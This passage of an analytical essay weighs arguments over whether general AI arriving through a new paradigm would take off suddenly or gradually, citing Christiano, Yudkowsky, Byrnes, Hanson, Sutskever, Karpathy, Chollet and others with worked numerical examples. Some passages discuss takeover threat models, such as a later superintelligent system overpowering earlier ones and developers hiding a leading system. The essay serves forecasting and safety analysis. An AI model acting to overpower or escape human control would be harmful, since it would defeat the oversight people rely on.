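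His scenario includes one prediction that people could check in advance. He told his interviewer that he expects "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss," because he thinks only the next paradigm could do every human job. If language models put a large share of people out of work and no new paradigm followed for years, he would be wrong. But he declined to name a level of unemployment that would prove him wrong, and said that some jobs may need little of the concept-building he thinks language models lack.

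## The case that it would arrive gradually

Byrnes's scenario requires the new paradigm to look unimportant until it is nearly superintelligent. People who expect a gradual arrival think somebody would first build a worse version that already mattered a great deal. Paul Christiano made this case in "Takeoff Speeds," a 2018 essay that Byrnes was still answering in 2025.

### A worse version first

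Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, bases the case for gradual arrival on two premises, that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something" and that a crappier general AI would have almost as big an impact. He thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

The longer essay adds an argument about profit. If a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world, and to collect six months of enormous profits.

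Christiano sees no reason for general AI to depend on a "secret sauce." He also expects developers who want general ability to accept higher costs or lower speed to get it sooner. By that reasoning, the first agent that really learned on the job might need a week of computing to absorb a day's experience. It wouldn't threaten most video editors' jobs, but a company that wanted to copy a rare skill might buy it, and the rest of the industry would learn that the method worked.

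In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree mainly about the second premise. Yudkowsky grants that people can nearly always find a precursor in hindsight. He denies that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights must have 95% of the finished system's ability, let alone a similar effect on the world. No cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but none was simply a slower version of it.

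His clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations. If each produces 1.001, every original neutron becomes about 22,000 over the same period. A tiny difference in the pile of uranium determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

Bitcoin and the airplane fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky suggests. Christiano's test is whether the first working version is already good enough to be a very big deal when developers build it. The Wright Flyer crossed a sharp threshold, but airplanes, like Bitcoin, took years to have a large effect. The atomic bomb is different because the first one could already destroy a city. A missing ingredient for general AI could therefore start working suddenly and still change the world gradually, if the first system to use it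 was weak enough.

Christiano considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view. The two have similar brains, yet only humans build spacecraft. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make every version of their AI useful. Yudkowsky answers that evolution stumbled on a small addition that worked in a huge range of fields at once, so AI developers could do the same. He is right that they could, but developers who test for usefulness at every step are more likely than evolution to find weaker versions of the addition first.

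AI coding has developed much as Christiano predicted in 2021, when he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants." He thought OpenAI's Codex model was not yet useful. Five years later Claude translated Bun in 11 days, and many useful systems had come out in between. But these were all language models, so their record is weaker evidence about how the first version of a different paradigm would perform. Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his economic test, at about 30%.

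Christiano's gradual path could also end very quickly. He imagines AI that doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again after six months, and again after three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …). Chip shortages and slow experiments would presumably interrupt the doublings long before then. Still, someone could accept everything he says about weaker versions and expect only a year or two between the first dramatic effects and something far more powerful.

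### Many tools and small innovations

Robin Hanson expected gradual progress for more general reasons. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says he expected an AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with different people inventing and improving different technologies over decades or centuries. People build on earlier inventions, as when mechanical gears led to the steam engine and then the railroad.

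On this view, most innovations are small, and a system is capable because it has many good tools. Suppose general ability is the average quality of 200 equally important tools. A discovery that makes one tool ten times better raises the average by only 4.5%. Doubling the average would take 22 more discoveries of the same size, spread over different tools.

Continual learning is a hard case for this argument because a better way of learning might improve all 200 tools at once. Hanson could reply that learning also depends on many tools. The continual-learning experiments partly support that reply, since different kinds of learning needed different kinds of update.

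Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted Hanson. He cites the breadth of GPT-3 and two DeepMind systems. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. He says only DeepMind knew how to combine the many pieces AlphaFold 2 needed, and that the system's performance shocked specialists.

Language models are strong evidence against the idea that every field needs its own AI system, since one model can write software, translate and discuss medicine. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that progress comes from many small innovations. Hanson himself has pointed out that a single general system can be the product of thousands of minor improvements. To cause a sudden jump, the missing ingredient would have to be unusually broad in its effects and unusually simple, so that one group could find it all at once.

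### Starting where the old method stops

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the way AI companies behave would make a new paradigm arrive gradually. He says new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue once an old method had stopped efficiently turning extra scale into better results. The leading laboratories have no need to take a risk on something else while language models keep improving. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try proposals they already have, until one works and progress resumes from where it stopped, at about the same rate.

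Suppose language models have been gaining 15 points a year on some broad measure of ability and stall at 130. Four months of confusion would put progress five points behind the earlier trend. Someone looking at a graph ten years later might not be able to find the change of paradigm.

This explains well why the new method would start near the old one's level. A laboratory has little reason to switch to a method that scores 60, and a method that scored 200 would have attracted attention while it was still improving. The claim that progress would then continue at the same pace is weaker. It might hold if progress depends mostly on how fast companies add chips and researchers, which a new method wouldn't change much. But a method that learns from far less data, as Byrnes expects, could gain much more from each added chip.

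The "few months" also fit poorly with the rest of Alexander's essay, in which the median wait for an advance as big as the language model is nine years. Both can be right only if somebody has already proposed the method that will work. If nobody has, the stall could last for years, and companies might keep building data centers, hoping to end it. With available computing growing tenfold every two years, the new method would have about 30 times as much to use after a three-year stall. So the most gradual outcome depends on the replacement being ready when language models stop improving.

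DeepMind and OpenAI are already working on new approaches, so Alexander's claim that laboratories won't pursue new paradigms may be too strong. Their work supports his conclusion, though, because there will be more tested proposals to choose from.

### Two lines that cross

A new paradigm could also overtake language models while they are still improving. Suppose language models now score 100 on a broad measure and gain 15 points a year, while a rival scores 20 on the same measure and gains 60 points a year.

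| Years from now | Language models | Rival | Best available | Gain over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | |
| 1 | 115 | 80 | 115 | 15 |
| 2 | 130 | 140 | 140 | 25 |
| 3 | 145 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| 4 | 160 | 260 | 260 | 60 |

The gap is 80 points and shrinks by 45 a year, so the lines cross after about 1.8 years, when both systems score about 127. The best available score then starts rising by 60 points a year instead of 15, but it doesn't jump, because the two systems are equally good when the lines cross. Christiano describes a similar speedup in his exchange with Yudkowsky. Total progress accelerates as a faster-growing contribution catches up with a larger, slower-growing one.

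Customers would still notice the change, because one year after the crossing the best system would score about 187, whereas language models alone would have reached 142. The difference equals three years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity, but many people would call it sudden.

The best available score jumps only if the rival makes a leap larger than the gap. At the end of the first year, the rival is 35 points behind. If a discovery adds 30 points overnight, the rival is still behind, and most customers never hear about it. If a discovery adds 100 points, the rival reaches 180 and the best available score rises by 65, or more than four years of progress at the old rate. When language models are already good, a small leap therefore leaves the best available score unchanged, and a large one raises it by less than the full leap.

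Secrecy can also turn smooth progress into a jump for outsiders. After the crossing, each month that the rival's developers keep it secret adds 3.75 points to the eventual jump, equal to three months of progress at the old rate. If they waited until the end of the third year, the best available score would go from 145 to 200 in a day. Christiano accepts a mild form of this. He expects usefulness to rise smoothly, "with step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something."

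A takeoff could be fast without a leap or a secret if the rival improved quickly enough. If it gained 600 points a year instead of 60, it would overtake language models in about seven weeks and be 49 points ahead a month later. Byrnes's central scenario is closer to this than to a literal jump, since he allows up to two years between obscurity and superintelligence.

People who expect a sudden jump therefore have to show that the new paradigm would make a single leap larger than the gap between it and language models, or that its developers would keep it hidden long after it took the lead. To argue for a fast takeoff without a jump, they need evidence that the new paradigm would improve extremely quickly. Showing that language models lack something doesn't establish any of these claims.

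People who expect a gradual arrival have just as much to prove. They need reasons to think that the rival would improve at a moderate pace as well as steadily, and that its developers would release it soon after it became competitive. The history of technology supports steady progress, and AI Impacts has seen no convincing argument that large discontinuities are more likely in AI. But it considers the question open, and a base rate can't show how fast a particular technology will improve.

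### A rival that nobody is watching

For the first 1.8 years in the example, almost nobody has a reason to buy the rival, because language models do everything it can do and do it better. It will therefore get little attention or money, as Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1*. Even if the rival improves perfectly smoothly, nearly everyone could be surprised when it overtakes language models, including governments that track only the best products.

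This is a serious problem for Christiano because his argument relies on profit to bring out the weaker versions. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a slightly worse AI may well exist, but its results may not be the ones that persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling up. The money could then arrive all at once. If it tripled the rival's pace at the crossing, from 60 points a year to 180, the best system a year later would score about 307 instead of 187.

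Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo could even support the objection. He says advances like AlphaGo happen when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and that a technology is easier to improve when nobody has spent much on it. He expects general AI to be different because companies will already have spent enormous sums on the relevant technology. But they have spent most of that money on language models, so a new paradigm might be in roughly the position Go was in before DeepMind started working on it.

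He doubts that AlphaGo was as large a break as Yudkowsky thinks and puts the jump at "more like a few years" of progress. In a later conversation with Yudkowsky, he asks whether neural networks would even produce a noticeable jump on a graph of chess engines' quality over time. Chess is a useful comparison because its programs were already much stronger. But even if AlphaGo was only a few years ahead of its trend, a jump of that size could matter far more in general AI than in a board game.

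Christiano agrees that a competitor that improves faster than the existing technology can produce "giant wins," but says the result depends on when people adopt it. He bets they will adopt it when it is still slightly worse than the existing technology, before it is a big leap forward. In the example, a competitor that scores 80 after one year and gains 60 a year is on course to take the lead about nine months later. An investor who saw those figures would have a strong reason to buy in early.

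Investors sometimes fund a promising approach before it leads to a product, as they have with AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. This weakens the claim that a rival has to beat language models before anyone will fund it. But the founders, Yann LeCun and David Silver, were already famous, so their success is weaker evidence that an unknown researcher with a strange learning algorithm could raise money. Byrnes's version also needs so little computing that its developers might not look for investors.

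The investor also needs a measure that shows the rival's early progress. ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed near zero while models were probably getting better at working out unfamiliar rules, and a new paradigm might score zero for years on tests designed for language models. Researchers could reduce this risk by testing how quickly small systems of every kind learn, rather than how much they know. A smooth trend on such a test would give some warning even if the systems were useless to customers.

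A rival would also be unlikely to overtake language models at every task at once. If it learned physical tasks well, it might overtake them at sorting parcels years before it could write a contract, a difference that a single overall score would not show. Warehouses would pay for it, and people would see it working. Developers could also attach it to a language model and sell the combination. The rival would come as a complete surprise only if it were worse than language models at nearly everything until shortly before it became better at nearly everything. That is possible if one general learning ability underlies all the others, but it is a much stronger claim than saying the rival would be unprofitable at first.

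Yudkowsky argues that regulation could also keep weak versions from having much visible effect. He says a company whose technology could end the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but officials would approve the car only some years later. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until very late. If he is right, Christiano's economic test could miss years of gradual technical progress. Regulation seems less likely to hide progress in software, and Yudkowsky himself said that if he bet on a jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business such as coding assistants.

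Byrnes has challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that would slow a new paradigm down. He also argues that a few intermediate stages would not make the transition safe. In his view, even if mediocre general AI spread around the world for five years, a later system equal to a million geniuses could outbid or overpower all of it. The gradual view is therefore most reassuring if, at every level of capability, each new system is only slightly better than the ones already in use.

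He suggests that the developers might not release anything in the meantime because they would need little revenue, their engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by selling it, and they might have safety concerns. The first two reasons depend on his guess that the work is cheap and nearly finished. If it required a large data center and several more years, the developers would need money, and a product would be the obvious way to get it.

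### If language models find the ingredient

The rival paradigm might also begin inside a company that makes language models. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling needn't solve continual learning directly, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher." He doubts this will happen soon, since he thinks going outside the current paradigm will be too hard for language models. Others are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two. If they are right, Transformer suggests, developers may not have to choose between scaling language models and looking for a successor.

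How much Marblestone's doubt matters depends on whether language models are bad at this kind of research or useless at it. Suppose finding the ingredient takes 2,000 person-years of work, so 100 people would need 20 years without help. Now suppose AI agents do as much useful work as another 100 people in the first year, and their contribution doubles every year. The search then takes just over four years. If the agents start out only a tenth as useful, it takes just over seven, because their contribution still doubles every year. If they contribute nothing, it still takes 20.

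Agents can help with much of the research, such as writing a new learning algorithm, trying it on a small problem and measuring whether it forgets less than the last one. Choosing which odd result to pursue with a thousand times more computing is harder, because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right.

If language models discovered the new paradigm, it would arrive as part of the progress people are already measuring. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay from Alexander's blog, describes how early AI systems could speed up AI research a little, later ones could speed it up more, and eventually they could do most of it. A new learning method would then be one more product of that research, like a better training recipe. Forecasters could extrapolate AI's growing contribution to research without knowing what the method was. Alexander's advice to forecast from the progress of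 language models would therefore hold, even though language models never became general AI themselves.

If AI agents did the research, a small, obscure group would be less likely to find the new paradigm first. The companies with the best agents would have thousands of them working on the problem, and the chips to test whatever they found. They could immediately try the new method on top of an existing model, so weak versions would probably appear in products. But a leading company would have good reasons to keep the method secret while its agents improved it, which would make the jump larger for outsiders when it was released.

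The new method could also be much better than the one that found it. The growth of automated research would help people predict when the new method will appear, but not how quickly it will improve. If language models spent five years gradually learning to do research and then found an algorithm that reached superintelligence in a month, the takeoff would still be fast even though the discovery was part of a gradual trend.

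## What takeoff the new-paradigm researchers themselves expect

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within a couple of years. Most well-known researchers who say that AI needs something new don't expect anything so sudden. They give quite different reasons, and some of those reasons wouldn't rule out a fast takeoff even if they were right.

### An event or a long process

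LeCun is the firmest of these researchers that there will be no sudden jump. "It's not going to be an event," he told the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, rejecting the idea that somebody will discover the secret of human-level AI and switch on a machine. He said researchers still had to build systems that learn from video how the world works, have a large memory, and plan at several levels. He thought getting all this to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more," partly because of problems nobody has run into yet. He still expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, according to the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*.

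He told Fridman that the first systems of the right kind might be about as smart as a cat or a parrot, and that researchers would improve them from there. A robot with a cat's grasp of the physical world would be hard to overlook, so people would have some warning.

But LeCun also seems to think that most of the difficulty comes early. According to the description of *EP20* (2025), a December episode of The Information Bottleneck podcast, he thinks the hardest problem in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, not a human. Sutton apparently agrees. In an interview with Karpathy, Patel quotes Sutton as saying that anyone who got to a squirrel would be "most of the way to AGI." If they are right, progress over a decade could be slow for nine years and very fast in the last.

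LeCun and Byrnes also disagree about hardware. LeCun told Fridman that matching the human brain would take roughly 100,000 to a million graphics processors, whereas Byrnes guesses that one gaming card would be enough. A company with 500,000 chips could run at least 500,000 human-level systems if Byrnes is right, but no more than five if LeCun is. This difference alone could explain much of their disagreement about the speed of takeoff.

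### A learner that goes out to work

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever described superintelligence as a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn. Such a system would be sent out to become a programmer or a doctor, and would go through a period of trial and error in each job. He said that humans are not general AIs in the usual sense either, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead.

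Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. The forum post *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q* complains that he offered no evidence for this, even though he admitted that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. The complaint is fair because nobody outside his company can judge ideas he has kept private.

Patel suggested two ways such a learner might lead to an explosion. It could become good at AI research and improve itself. Or copies of it could work in jobs throughout the economy at once and combine what they learned. People can't combine what they learn in this way, so the combined model would know how to do far more than any person, even if nobody improved the learning algorithm.

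Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but hard to predict, because the world is large, its parts move at different speeds, and some countries would regulate AI more than others. He also expected several companies to build such systems at about the same time and then specialize. A company that had spent heavily on learning litigation, for example, would be hard to catch. Patel objected that the first company with a human-like learner could put a copy in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument and answered only that he had a strong intuition it would not happen.

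He had also become more favorable to releasing AI in stages, since people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. Even if his company went straight for superintelligence, he said, it would release the result gradually. But the pace of release is the company's choice, so a system could become superhuman inside the company in a few weeks and still take several years to reach everyone else.

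### Patel's two accounts of continual learning

In his June 2025 essay, Patel expected a huge discontinuity in the value of AI models once someone solved continual learning, although he thought broken early versions would come first. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he compared continual learning to in-context learning, which researchers have been improving since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. He predicted that in 2026 a lab would release something it called continual learning, that its rivals would soon work out how to copy it, and that the human-level version would take another 5 to 10 years.

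These predictions conflict less than they seem to. The June one is mainly about how much a complete solution would be worth, and the December one is about how it will arrive. Patel doesn't expect a complete solution to appear suddenly, but he still says that if one did, the company that had it would win outright.

The evidence from 2026 fits the December account fairly well. Cursor's Composer learns from its users every few hours, and its reported gains are a few percent. But the comparison with in-context learning is less reassuring than Patel suggests, because GPT-3 made that ability famous all at once and the slow improvement came afterward. Continual learning could also arrive as a shock and then improve slowly.

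Patel also gives a reason why steady technical progress could have a sudden economic effect. In knowledge work, a small share of people produce much of the value, whereas all the copies of a model are about equally capable. If the best five people in a field of 100 produce half its value, each of them produces 19 times as much as each of the others. If a model then improved from the ordinary level to the top level, every copy of it would become 19 times as valuable. Patel therefore thinks people will overestimate AI at first, when they compare it with the average worker, and underestimate it later.

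### Two percent growth

Karpathy doesn't expect AI to cause a jump in economic growth. He told Patel in October 2025 that he had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in economic growth figures and couldn't find it, because each spread so slowly. He expects AI to follow "the same pattern," with growth staying at around 2% a year. In his view, the world has been in an intelligence explosion for decades, and compilers, search engines and coding assistants are part of it.

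He expects AI itself to improve in the same way, through better data, chips, software and algorithms, with no single factor dominating. He describes this as "everything plus 20%." Such progress need not be slow, since four improvements of 20% multiply to a little over a doubling.

Patel replied that an AI able to replace a person would differ from earlier technologies because it would be labor itself, like adding billions of workers to the world. He noted that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% a year with the Industrial Revolution, though no single invention was responsible, and thought AI might raise it to 20%. Hong Kong and Shenzhen have grown by more than 10% a year for long periods, although they were catching up with richer places. Both men therefore expect no single decisive moment, but they describe very different futures. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while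 one growing at 20% doubles in under four, fast enough for the first doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

Karpathy guesses that digital work, meaning work somebody could do from home, makes up only 10% to 20% of the economy, which helps his case. Suppose AI did all of that work for free, the people who had done it moved into other jobs, and the economy needed digital and other work in fixed proportions. Even at the 20% figure, output would rise by only a quarter. Spread over ten years, that rise would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth.

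The calculation assumes that AI does existing work and invents nothing, but Karpathy himself expects AI to automate invention too. If AI designed better robots, it would soon be able to do work in the other 80% of the economy. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a commentary on the interview, calls his position indefensible, partly because he seems to deny the premise of general AI. That criticism is hard to answer if general AI means a system that can do any economically valuable task, which is Karpathy's preferred definition. His forecast makes more sense as a claim that AI will keep failing at some tasks for a long time.

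His date is also an impression. In *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he says that he has watched about 15 years of predictions, that he considers the remaining problems difficult but solvable, and that "it just feels like a decade to me." Fortune (2025) reported that he thought general AI was "at least a decade away," which turned his average guess into a minimum.

### Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion

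Chollet went further than the others in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." He argued against the idea that an AI slightly smarter than people would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, until human intelligence was far behind. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the same year.

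Chollet argued that all intelligence is specialized. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, since children who grow up without human company never develop normal human abilities. On this view, improving a brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent.

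Yudkowsky replied that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds without any patterns, and that nobody lives in one. He used a coin that may be biased. A simple rule from the 18th century says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

After 1,000 heads in a row, the rule gives a 99.9% chance of another. A predictor that assigns equal probability to every possible sequence would still give 50%. The rule does worse than that predictor on some sequences, but it does better in any world where past outcomes help predict future ones. One method can therefore be much more general than another in practice, even though neither is better across every possible world.

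He also doubted that the octopus mattered, because people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, just as they learn to fly airplanes. Isolated children show that human brains evolved to expect company, but an engineer could design a mind that didn't need it. His best example was AlphaGo Zero, which in three days learned to play Go far better than any human by playing against itself, without records of human games.

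Yudkowsky has the stronger arguments in these exchanges, but Chollet's argument about bottlenecks is harder to dismiss. On Lex Fridman's podcast in about 2019 (*François Chollet*), he agreed that systems can improve themselves and said that science already does, since it produces better instruments and computers that speed up research. But he argued that whenever one part of such a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck. He said that science uses exponentially growing resources to make roughly constant progress, and cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries and the ratings showed no acceleration.

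Even if Chollet is right about science, a large burst of progress is possible. Suppose that every 20 years of progress makes the next discovery twice as hard, and that the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, which keeps progress constant. If AI then multiplied the number of researchers by 1,000 overnight and added no more after that, they would make a century's worth of ordinary progress in about 11 months, but the next century's worth would take almost 29 years. This kind of bottleneck limits how long a burst lasts much more than how fast it starts. A bottleneck that more researchers could not relieve, such as the time an experiment takes, would slow progress from the beginning.

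Chollet made these arguments before GPT-3. He later set out to build a human-like learner at Ndea, which is compatible with thinking that such a learner would not cause an intelligence explosion. He also told Fridman that runaway improvement within one specialized field was probably possible to some extent.

### The forecasts compared

The table includes Byrnes for comparison. A blank cell does not mean that a researcher has never addressed the question.

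| Researcher | Missing ingredient | Date expected | Jump or gradual | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models, memory, planning | At least a decade from 2024, probably much more | Gradual | Many parts have to work together |
| Sutskever | Reliable generalization | 5 to 20 years from 2025 | Gradual release, perhaps very rapid growth | AI will learn on the job, and the world moves at different speeds |
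| Karpathy | Continual learning, among other things | About a decade from 2025 | Gradual | Earlier technologies spread slowly and left growth unchanged |
| Patel | Continual learning | One or two decades from 2025 | Gradual, with an enormous eventual effect | Early versions will be partial, and rivals will copy them |
| Chollet | Program synthesis | | Gradual | Each improvement exposes a new bottleneck |
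| Hassabis | Perhaps one or two big ideas | 5 to 10 years from January 2026 | | |
| Sutton | Goals and learning from experience | | | |
| Silver | Learning from experience | | | |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | | | |
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | 5 to 25 years from 2025 | Jump | The method will look useless until it is nearly finished |

### Why they disagree about speed

One cause is the number of ingredients. LeCun lists several, while Sutskever talks about a single principle, which seems likelier to arrive all at once. Whether each part is useful without the others matters more. LeCun's cat-level system would have crude forms of memory, planning and a world model, and developers could improve them together. If they instead perfected one part at a time, and no part was much use alone, adding the last one could bring a jump even if the list was long.

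Sutskever told Patel that good ideas have not needed much computing power to test. AlexNet used two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he compared to about two of today's. This supports Byrnes's belief that a small group could make the discovery. But a single idea can also take effect slowly. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after people had spent time testing it with more and more computing power.

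The researchers also differ about what copies gain by sharing what they learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel relays a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that agents could bring lessons from their work back to a central model, which would train on all of them. Patel expects this kind of learning to be the main source of improvement after general AI arrives. He doesn't expect runaway improvement, partly because he thinks the returns will diminish. Each of the first 1,000 AI consultants might learn a great deal on the job and the next 1,000 less, while the millionth would probably see nothing important that the others had missed. If every tenfold increase in copies halved the remaining mistakes, going from one copy to 1,000 would eliminate 87.5% of the original mistakes, and adding another 999,000 copies would eliminate only about 11% more.

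But the first part of that curve is steep. A company could go from one copy to 1,000 in an afternoon, so pooling might rapidly improve performance in common jobs before the returns diminished. Sutskever sees a similar limit in research. He doubts that many copies of himself would add much, because a research team needs people who think differently.

Patel and LeCun both expect competitors to catch up quickly. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that other groups reproduced AlphaGo within three months, and that knowing something is possible makes it worth trying. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 support their view, since three companies reached similar results within about ten weeks. This is a good reason to doubt that one company would keep a large lead, but it doesn't suggest a slow takeoff, because the world would change faster if every company had the new method within three months.

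Physical experience is another source of disagreement. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because a computer can play a game of Go in very little time, while a warehouse robot has to wait for the boxes to move. Karpathy expects AI to automate digital work first and physical work some time later. Patel thinks the delay could be short, because people can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice. The robots are therefore already good enough for many tasks, but they lack an AI that learns as well as a person does.

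Copies can also gather physical experience in parallel. Ten thousand robots working for one day would collect about 27 years of it. They would learn a lot about picking up boxes, but nothing about how a gripper wears out over a year. The need for physical experience therefore probably slows progress much more in some kinds of work than in others, and AI research is mostly digital.

### Missing ingredients and long timelines

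Everyone in the table who gave a date expected general AI to be at least five years away. Amodei, who thinks nothing especially hard is missing, expected it in 2026 or 2027. So people who think an ingredient is missing seem to expect general AI later.

This is weak evidence of a general pattern. Only seven people gave dates, counting Amodei, so he would have a one-in-seven chance of giving the earliest even if their dates had nothing to do with their views about missing ingredients. The seven are not a random sample either. Patel is one of them, and Karpathy and Sutskever gave their dates on his podcast. Several others who think something is missing, including Sutton, Silver and Marcus, are not counted because they gave no date here. The seven also mean different things by general AI, and Hassabis's standard is especially high.

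The causation could also run the other way. Someone who expects general AI next year, perhaps because of a trend on a graph, has little reason to call a remaining problem a missing ingredient rather than next year's work. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas came close to treating continual learning this way when he forecast, according to Transformer, that it would have a satisfying solution in 2026.

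Even if general AI needs a missing ingredient, it could arrive soon if AI helps find that ingredient. A reader replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* explains how this happens in the *AI 2027* scenario. Companies first find ways to update their models monthly, then weekly. Partway through 2027, AI-assisted research produces a more human-like way of learning, which the reader calls a paradigm change. The reader expects something similar, but later.

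Among the people who think something is missing, those who think more is missing don't reliably give later dates. Hassabis calls for the most modest changes and does give the earliest range. But Patel, who expects many successive improvements rather than a new architecture, gives later dates than Karpathy and about the same dates as Byrnes, who wants to start again with a different kind of algorithm.

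The dates researchers forecast are an even poorer guide to how fast a takeoff they expect. Sutskever's forecast of 5 to 20 years nearly matches Byrnes's 5 to 25, yet Sutskever expects several companies to release their systems in stages, while Byrnes expects one obscure project to overtake everything. One could test these relationships properly by surveying a broad sample of researchers on what is missing, when they expect general AI and how quickly it would then improve. The AAAI survey reached 475 people, but its question about scaling only partly covered what is missing.
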